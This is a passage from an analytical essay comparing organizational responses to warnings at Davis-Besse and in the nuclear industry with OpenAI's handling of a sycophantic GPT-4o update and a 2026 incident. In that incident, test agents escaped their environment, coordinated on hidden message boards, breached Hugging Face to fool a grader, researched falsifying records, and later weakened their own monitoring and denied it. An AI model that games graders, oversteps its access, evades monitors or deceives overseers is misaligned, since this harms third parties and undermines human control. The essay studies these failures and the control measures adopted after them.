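| Question | The industry after Three Mile Island | Davis-Besse before the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence arrived, and who received it? | An accident that everybody knew about | Videos, clogged coolers and rust, known to engineers, some managers and the NRC |
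| Did leaders see a threat, to what, and from where? | Yes, to the whole industry, partly from its own poor practices | Mostly to the schedule and to keeping the plant running |
| Where did decisions move? | Companies gave some influence to INPO and to one another | No clear move; managers and engineers handled the leaks as routine work |
| Did information flow less or more? | Much more between companies, though not to the public | Plenty was recorded, but few people put it together |
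| Did resources, routines or neither change? | Both | Engineering shrank, and cleaning replaced the search for the cause |

Davis-Besse is mainly a case of normalization of deviance. The NRC's task force wrote that the symptoms had become part of everyday operation, and for most of the period there is no sign that managers felt under threat. The exception was the autumn of 2001, when the company, faced with a shutdown order, defended its usual schedule and gave the regulator misleading information. This fits the tightening branch of threat-rigidity theory, but a company that only wanted to avoid the cost of an early shutdown might have done the same.

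The industry's response in 1979 fits the other branch of the theory, in which people who blame their own failings loosen control and let information circulate. The fit is imperfect because INPO, a central body, also gained influence over companies that had been free to ignore one another. The threat seems to have made companies more open because the accident was too public to explain away and any company could suffer for another's mistakes. Secrets about safety had little commercial value, and the regulator was ready to act if the companies did not. Confidentiality made it easier for them to be frank with one another.

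By the late 1990s, most of these conditions still held for the industry as a whole, but the accident was 20 years in the past. At Davis-Besse, the daily pressure on staff came from the refuelling schedule. The plant stayed shut for two years after the discovery, far longer than any inspection would have taken. The NRC's senior managers accepted 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. One recommendation was to reassess the agency's ability to learn from failures over the longer term. The office responsible for that learning had closed in 1999.

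## How OpenAI handled early warnings, from the GPT-4o update to the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI has twice had warnings before its models caused trouble. In April 2025, it released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, although some testers had felt uneasy about the update. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) left their test environment at OpenAI and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May.

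Most of the record comes from OpenAI, which published its accounts of both incidents after the public had learned of the harm. The accounts are fairly credible where the company admits mistakes, since it had little reason to invent them. They are less useful for understanding what its managers were thinking.

### The update that flattered its users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates in about a year to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The version released on 24 and 25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it can be dangerous for someone who turns to a chatbot during a mental health crisis.

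Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests, mostly for ways a malicious user could do harm. Experienced staff also judged the model's behavior by talking to it, in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users.

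The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. Its ongoing research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, was not yet part of the launch review.

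The GPT-4o update had good scores, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. In its account, OpenAI does not identify who made the decision.

The testers' unease was hard to weigh. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, says that a company checks hundreds of signals before such a release, and that people who sense something odd in a model may start to doubt their own impressions. A manager who delayed the launch would have had to justify trusting a feeling over a long list of favourable results. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

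The favourable A/B test results were also weak evidence that the testers were wrong. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test, which OpenAI counted as evidence that the model was good, used the same kind of ratings, so a flattering model would be expected to do well on it.

As with Roger Boisjoly's doubts about Challenger's cold seals, the burden of proof fell on the people who had misgivings they could not quantify.

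### A quick reversal and a promise about launches

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday. By Sunday, users' feedback and internal signals had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Performance-feedback theory explains this episode better than organizational rigidity does. Before the launch, results were above the company's targets, and it had no target for sycophancy, so nobody had a strong reason to look for a problem. Once complaints arrived, the company searched for a cause and changed course within days, which was easier because the old version was still available. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its leaders felt threatened when they approved the update.

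OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let users opt into a trial phase to give feedback. Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, said publicly that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

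These promises addressed the actual mistake and, if kept, would change OpenAI's procedures as well as its spending. But they were about launches, and OpenAI never planned to release the internal model that did most of the damage in July 2026, so a better launch review would not have applied to it.

### What staff saw in May and June 2026

OpenAI was testing that model on ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI can find and exploit security flaws in software. The company had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released. To measure the models' full abilities, it ran the tests without some of the safeguards it uses for customers.

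The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. But in late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with others, and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI disclosed this in its technical report on the incident in August. The company did not identify the team or say whom it told, if anyone.

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that two employees had also emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company then added no security measures. Reporters saw the messages, so they are some of the best evidence of what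 senior people thought before the intrusion, though the article dates them only to "months before".

On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasoning. One likely explanation is that they expected a hacking test to set off alerts about hacking. The operators at Davis-Besse, whose leak detectors kept clogging, also had an explanation that let them carry on. The on-call staff also did not know that agents had gained administrator access to an internal software service the day before, which OpenAI did not discover until July.

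Still, the staff knew that agents were communicating without permission, which has little to do with whether a model can find a flaw in a program. Nobody appears to have connected this with what the other team saw in May.

### A repair that did not reach the cause

On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the same internal service, and it stopped working. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Responders found the unauthorized administrator access, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service with tighter controls and reported the flaw to the service's vendor.

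Tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI staff explained a month later, at the Black Hat security conference, that they had believed the problem was fixed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

The response was quick and fairly thorough for a software flaw. It dealt with how the agents had gained access, but not with why agents on separate tasks were cooperating to gain it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not yet understood the wider implications of the message board and the internet access. The leaders responsible for the response did not know that the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect.

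On-call staff who responded to security alerts had found the board eight days earlier, but the information did not reach the leaders who handled the next alert. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, did get their warning to NASA's managers in a teleconference.

Erasing the board did not change what the model had learned. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that this behaviour had increased during one of the model's training runs. Agents reached the internet again within hours of the restart and had a new message board by 8 July.

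Security teams most often respond to a flaw by patching it and resuming work, which usually works when the intruder is a person who then has to find another way in. Here the intruder was the model being tested, so when the company resumed the tests, it also restarted the intruder. The outage on 4 July also resembled the near misses from which airlines learned little, because the only visible harm was a broken internal service, and no visible problem remained once the service was restored.

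### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The alert that led OpenAI to discover its role in the Hugging Face intrusion came on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were still attacking. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that these matched credentials taken in the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July.

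OpenAI discovered the intrusion partly because the agents went on to attack OpenAI too. If they had stopped on 13 July, Hugging Face might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI first, since its investigators had already found traces leading to one of OpenAI's servers.

The monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the test, as Forlini (2026) emphasized in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had tools that check a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons through a task. They covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring at that time would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

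This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company had by then used the incident to improve how it detected this kind of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, OpenAI had an alert, a correct account of which test was responsible and about two weeks to act, but the run continued.

### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

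About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the agents that had already been using the board for several hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They had worked out the answers by other means, but their reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to evade, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

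The agents discussed much of this openly in their chains of thought. They acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their assigned task, and a few refused to take part for that reason. They also researched ways to falsify records of their actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts they ran small tests of these methods. The investigators found that the agents aimed to deceive the grader rather than people. Someone without much expertise could have seen that something was badly wrong by reading the agents' reasoning during the attack.

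METR also reports that several OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. Knowledge of the problem may have been fairly widespread before the intrusion, or the researchers may have learned about the earlier boards only once OpenAI began searching its old records. That search had already begun when they were interviewed in late July and August.

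The investigators can say much less about the company. OpenAI limited their inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

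METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. The investigators had so much text to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they warned that its analysis could be mistaken or even deceptive. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions in drafting the report. To their credit, they disclosed these pressures, and they stand by their conclusions.

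Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident. The comparison with Challenger supports their concern, because the Rogers Commission could ask Lawrence Mulloy under oath why he had not mentioned the seals to his superiors. Nobody has published a similar interview with the on-call staff of 27 June or with whoever approved the restart on 7 July.

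### Who could have stopped the tests

Consistent with threat-rigidity theory, the tests continued after each warning, apart from a short interruption in July, and information did not reach the people who needed it. The theory also predicts that control becomes more centralized under threat, but the evidence suggests the opposite. On-call staff made the decision on 27 June, and a different set of responders and leaders handled the incident of 5 July. The team that noticed the message board in May apparently had no established way to turn what it saw into a decision.

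OpenAI blamed weaknesses in how it had responded to and escalated early signs of misbehaviour. It has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that these were unclear before. The failure resembles the one that delayed Bert Dunn's memo at Babcock & Wilcox.

The problem was difficult partly because no department was clearly responsible for it. OpenAI noted that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents. A security engineer would have seen the agents as intruders exploiting a flaw. A researcher who studies how models behave might have been more interested in why the agents were cooperating, so each group could have done its own job competently and still missed the danger.

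The emails to executives show that the company's leaders were also involved. In *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of The New York Times' reporting, 杨 (2026) reports that employees also said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. If the employees are right, a few senior people had considerable control over overall security, even though junior staff decided what to do about a particular alert.

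But the employees were describing how the company normally worked, and nothing suggests that decisions became more concentrated as the warnings accumulated.

The executives may have influenced the decision of 27 June without making it. Staff who know that their superiors want the tests finished quickly might hesitate to stop one, much as the juniors in Driskell and Salas's experiment deferred more under threat. But no published evidence shows that the on-call staff knew about the emails or felt this pressure.

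It is also unclear whether more central control would have prevented the intrusion. A senior manager who received both the May observation and the June alert would have been much more likely to recognize the pattern. But the executives who answered the emails had heard a warning about monitoring and chose speed. Sending them every alert would have given them the information they lacked, but they might still have made the same decision.

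### Whether anyone felt threatened

The two employees who wrote the emails clearly saw a danger. The executives' reply mentioned the release date, which suggests that they wanted to avoid delay, as NASA's managers did. But people can care about a deadline without feeling threatened, and if a company always hurries its tests, hurrying another one doesn't mean it has become rigid.

There is even less evidence about the responders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The most natural reading of what it did publish is that the responders saw a technical fault during a difficult test and expected to fix it. Models often cheat on tests, and OpenAI had patched most of the tricks it found, so another odd trick may not have seemed alarming. This would be closer to normalization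 of deviance than to threat rigidity. However, the published record covers only a few weeks of warnings, compared with years at NASA and Davis-Besse.

The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators describes being surprised by the incident despite working on such risks professionally. Nobody had previously documented hundreds of agents organizing an attack on another company. The on-call staff could not fairly have been expected to predict such an attack on 27 June, but they did not need to predict it to pause a test in which agents were ignoring their limits.

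OpenAI seems to have been undecided about how much to concede. The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stated more bluntly that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several of them.

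Other reports suggest that the handling of these warnings was not unusual for the company. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some employees had raised concerns about its security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that the company took every safety concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but needed to improve faster. Boeing's chief executive had also pointed to reporting channels after the 737 MAX crashes. At OpenAI, the two employees did reach the executives, so a lack of reporting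 channels was not the problem in their case.

The threat to OpenAI was clear by 21 July, and the company then paused some of its training and rewrote its procedures. The evidence about the period before that date fits slow communication and ordinary schedule pressure at least as well as it fits threat rigidity. The messages that staff exchanged between 27 June and 7 July could help show which explanation is right. They may become public, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and other states have asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

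## What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face intrusion

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, its leaders could no longer treat the agents' behaviour as a technical fault in a difficult test. The company had harmed an outsider, and reporters, researchers and state officials wanted explanations. The following months are therefore a better test of threat-rigidity theory than the weeks before the disclosure, and what happened matched some of the theory's predictions better than others.

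Much still depends on whom people at OpenAI blamed. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) quotes Kai Chen, a research lead on the team that tries to make the company's models behave as intended. Chen attributed the incidents to "a combination" of models improving faster than expected and things the company could do better. That answer is consistent with both branches of the theory, in which control either tightens or loosens. Chen was also speaking to reporters two months after the intrusion, so the remark is weak evidence of what executives said to one another in July.

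### Who can stop a test

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the known workloads of the internal-only model family behind most of the attack and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version, which suggests the company had lacked a complete list of what it was running. Teams reported regularly to executives throughout. Central control of this kind is normal in an emergency, so the lasting rules are better evidence of how the company changed.

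In its technical report, published in late August, OpenAI announced steps to "centralize and standardize" its response to incidents. The most important new rule, however, gives junior staff more authority.

Automated monitors now check the reasoning and actions of many agents during training and testing for problems such as deception or attempts to bypass security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, and whoever answers is allowed to end the experiment. If the safety, security and research staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

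Under the new rule, the on-call staff would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they had needed a reason to stop it. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as NASA normally did before a launch.

It is less clear that the 30-minute limit would have stopped the test on 27 June. If the on-call staff expected a hacking test to set off alarms, they might well have dismissed this alarm as false. The list of triggers that OpenAI is drawing up matters more. It includes unauthorized coordination between agents in separate runs, so the message board alone would have been a reason to escalate, even if the hacking looked ordinary.

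A response within an hour would probably have been soon enough in July, when the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of its servers. A faster model would leave less time, and OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered the alert.

False alarms could weaken the rule over time. Suppose a company monitors 20,000 tasks a day and its monitors wrongly raise a serious alert for one in 10,000. Staff would be paged for about 60 false alarms a month, many of them at night. They might learn to find innocent explanations very quickly, much as the staff at Davis-Besse got used to cleaning clogged air coolers.

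### Whether control became more central

Much of the plan had not yet been carried out in August. OpenAI had yet to specify which teams must join a response to misbehaving agents, or who could decide to isolate systems, tell affected outsiders or approve a restart. It was still building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once. Without such tools, a responder may have the authority to stop tests but no quick way to do it.

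The decision to stop a test is now clearer for lower-level staff, while the decision to restart one may well move to more senior staff, because somebody will have to approve it. This seems sensible, since an unnecessary stop wastes some time and computing power, but a premature restart can do far more harm, as the one on 7 July did.

Staw and his co-authors also expected threatened organizations to formalize their procedures, and OpenAI has done so. But a rule that lets a junior employee halt an expensive test at three in the morning doesn't seem rigid. It seems intended to give on-call staff the authority to stop a test, which they lacked, or did not know they had, in June.

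Senior oversight of safety at OpenAI seems to have changed little. Under the company's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for the most capable models. Executives can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's technical report describes much the same arrangement.

Employees who lose an argument about whether to disclose an incident can now appeal to senior leadership, according to Fried and Sabin. This will help if a middle manager blocks disclosure, but it would have done little for the two employees who emailed executives before the intrusion, since they had already reached senior leadership.

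### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI was slow to explain itself. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions on 23 July and said OpenAI was still investigating. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail so that people could learn from the case "rather than blowing past it". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for another AI company, asked whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which later helped examine the agents' behaviour, published a list of 13 points to explore.

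Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Brockman promised a technical report but gave no date. Staff described parts of the attack at the Black Hat conference on 5 August, and the full report followed later that month. This does not look like concealment, because Brockman spoke so soon after the disclosure and investigators had an enormous number of records to search. For comparison, the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster took about four months.

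OpenAI is candid about the agents in the technical report. Its timeline is often accurate to the minute, and the report includes the 27 June advice to let the test continue, which OpenAI could have left out without most readers noticing. The report contains much less about what managers thought and why.

Legal advice is one possible reason. Outside lawyers worked on the investigation, and OpenAI lists the security company CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist them. American companies often set up investigations this way after a breach, because work done to help lawyers give advice or prepare for a lawsuit can sometimes be kept from an opponent. No published evidence shows that lawyers removed anything from the report, but this arrangement gives a company a reason to write down less about its managers' decisions, or to keep what it writes private. Testing threat-rigidity theory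 requires information about those decisions.

OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions of agents in millions of earlier training and test runs for behaviour like that seen in July. An organization that was restricting information would be unlikely to do this, because a search on that scale was almost certain to find more problems.

OpenAI began to publish other cases of misbehaviour by its models on 16 September, when it disclosed six. They included models hiding their mistakes, looking for credentials they had no permission to use and putting files on the public internet. The earliest case dated from the previous October. A month later the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

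OpenAI published its cases for any competitor to read, although it chose which ones to publish. The American nuclear companies had shared their failures privately. Chen told Fried and Sabin that publishing the cases was voluntary, because the industry had no common standard for disclosure.

Any employee can now flag a suspected case for safety and alignment staff to review. OpenAI aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve outsiders, go on a slower track. Legal and security obligations can delay publication of the details, though the company may issue an early notice.

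These targets cover the time between sorting a case and publishing it, but not the time it takes to notice one, which may have been the longer delay for many of the first 19. A company could meet every deadline and still publish a case a year after it happened.

### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

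How badly this reflects on OpenAI depends on when its staff found out. If they found the breach in September while searching old records, the failure was mainly in monitoring, as with the message board. If they knew in July or August, somebody either decided to wait or failed to pass the news on while the company was publicly promising openness. Such a delay would fit the theory's prediction about information much better than anything else OpenAI did in these months.

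The company was capable of telling a victim quickly, as it had shown with Hugging Face on 20 July.

The September targets might not have helped Australia. A breach of a foreign government's system is the sort of complex case that goes on the slow track, and the targets cover publication rather than private warnings to the people affected. OpenAI's technical report does list notifying affected parties among the decisions that need a clear owner, and the Medicare case suggests that this was one of the more urgent ones.

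### Why OpenAI paused its training

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any development because of safety concerns. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for the latest models it planned to release. The largest run of this kind was still on hold. Smaller runs, other research and work on products continued.

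OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, begins with two developments that had underscored the risks, the first of which is the intrusion.

The second was a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, disclosed that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra. Critical is the level above High in the Preparedness Framework, and a model that reaches it needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The company therefore slowed its work on Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told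 the administration about the delay.

OpenAI shut down the model behind the attack in July, before it had the Astra results, so it must have been responding to the intrusion. It slowed Astra under a rule it had written before either event. The two-week pause is harder to attribute to one cause. OpenAI spent it strengthening its research environments and expanding its monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The intrusion had exposed weaknesses in both.

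OpenAI's statement to reporters may still be partly true, because many of its methods for improving models' behaviour were in development well before July. The two developments were also more connected than they sound. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but on 19 July another model from the same family regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

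A written rule can trigger a pause without a public scandal. The rule appears to have worked in Astra's case, where the company slowed down within days of a worrying test result, before the model had done any known harm.

But OpenAI was rewriting the rule at the same time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had decided its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. The revision could well be stricter, and the monitoring requirements announced with it certainly were. Still, a developer that revises its limits just as a model reaches one has an opportunity to loosen them. The limit on O-ring erosion before the loss of Challenger is an uncomfortable precedent, because engineers had set it after seeing the latest damage.

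### How soon the work resumed

On 28 August, ten days after announcing a hold on the largest run, OpenAI restarted the run with new safety and security requirements in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On 1 September, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that a broad release was coming soon. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, about a month after OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating. By 17 November, the research group Epoch AI was comparing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its rivals in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

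After a few weeks of disruption, OpenAI was again training and releasing larger models, which could be read as the dominant response that threat rigidity predicts. But the framework requires safeguards rather than a permanent halt, and OpenAI did change the product by limiting Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A company with a functioning rule would also resume work after meeting a stated condition.

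An outsider would need to know whether anyone had written down in August which results would keep the run on hold or Astra unreleased to choose between these readings. If someone had, ten days might only mean that the engineers were nearly finished. If managers instead settled on a date and then judged the safeguards adequate, they were still putting the schedule first.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders talked about slowing down. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki thought AI developers might need to slow down as AI automated more research and monitoring became less reliable. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable.

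Less than two weeks later, Altman argued that the world should accept some risk of misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweighed them. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) presented this as a reply to Anthropic's call for slower development. The two positions are compatible if hacks can be separated from catastrophes. That distinction was hard to draw on 27 June, when people could see only a hack and nobody knew how far it would go.

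These statements are poor evidence of how OpenAI behaved. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues distinguished display from practice, and a speech to the Security Council is almost entirely display. By 30 November, Altman and Brockman were proposing shared safety standards for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A company would make such a proposal whether it sincerely wanted to slow down or wanted to avoid slowing down alone.

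### More computing power and some new habits

OpenAI moved resources into the new problem, as the threatened newspapers Clark Gilbert studied did. It now requires new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin reported that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation had probably cost another $4 million to $15 million.

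The 20% monitoring overhead is more convincing than a one-off budget increase because OpenAI bears it every time it trains a model. But it also gives managers a lasting reason to cut back the monitoring once the intrusion is no longer recent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed its office for studying failures in much the same circumstances.

Unlike many of the newspapers, OpenAI also changed some of its routines. The most significant change concerns models it uses but does not release. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, in Pachocki's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its risk processes in May 2026 covered internally deployed models only in some cases. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal use as a separate stage, with behavioural tests and close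 monitoring. This departs from a system built around public launches and fills the gap left by the 2025 promises about GPT-4o.

OpenAI also began using its strongest models to try to break out of its new test environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Agents had done much the same things without permission in the summer. Finding these weaknesses through deliberate testing is a considerable improvement, though it is not reassuring that the new environments still had them.

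The new routines rely heavily on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. This probably fits the pattern Gilbert described, since a company that builds AI has responded to dangerous AI by running more of it. OpenAI may have had little alternative, because no human team could read everything that thousands of agents write. But some of the monitoring depends on a model's chain of thought, and research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this text does not always reflect a model's real goals. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI knew about the problem and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions. Three weeks later, he warned that monitoring would become less reliable.

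### A resignation and a weakness in the monitoring

By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

Robinson's view is one person's judgement, but it deserves some weight because the person in charge of those reports is well placed to compare what tests find with what a company does about it. "Broken" could mean that the culture had got worse under pressure or that it had been poor for years, and only the first would support threat-rigidity theory. If employees were warning about security before ChatGPT launched, as Reuters reported, the second seems at least as likely.

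OpenAI's reply was about controls and pace. Robinson could accept all of it and still think the culture was broken. Boeing had sound written procedures too, and its employees still feared retaliation. Evidence about whether OpenAI's staff have the same fear would have to come from them, ideally through an anonymous survey repeated over several years. One public resignation shows that at least one informed person was willing to dissent openly, but not how many others kept quiet. It also removed a critic from the place where the decisions were made.

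On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News covered the disclosure in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

This is a problem for the new system because the 30-minute rule depends on a monitor raising the alarm. On-call staff have full authority to stop a run, but they cannot use it if no alert reaches them. The company had moved money, rewritten procedures and given junior staff more power, but all of these changes depended on monitoring software that its own agents had managed to weaken.

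The same disclosure is also some of the better evidence that OpenAI was releasing information faster. These cases were recent when OpenAI published them, whereas it had taken nearly a year to publish the oldest of the first six. The company suggested that the agents might only have been too persistent, which it called "benign", but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

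## Anthropic: restricted releases, revised commitments and public dissent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made several of its main safety decisions before anyone had reported serious harm, whereas OpenAI rewrote its rules after its agents had attacked another company. Anthropic's decisions are useful evidence of how a developer treats a warning while it still has time to choose its response.

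### A precaution with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic calls its frontier safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025, the policy required stricter safeguards for any model that reached a set level of dangerous ability, and for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below it.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic could not determine whether the model could give serious help to someone making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It applied stricter safeguards to the release despite this uncertainty. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards. Classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, blocked a narrow range of information about such weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. One limited how fast data could leave the company's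 systems, which would slow a thief trying to copy the very large file of weights.

Anthropic did not name the people who made the decision. It called the step proactive, but its policy, as the company described it, may have left it little choice, since nobody had shown that the model was safely below the threshold. Either way, the burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted lighter safeguards. On the night before Challenger's launch, that burden had shifted to the Thiokol engineers who argued against launching.

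Anthropic had begun work on safeguards that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need, so it could add them to Opus 4 and still launch the model.

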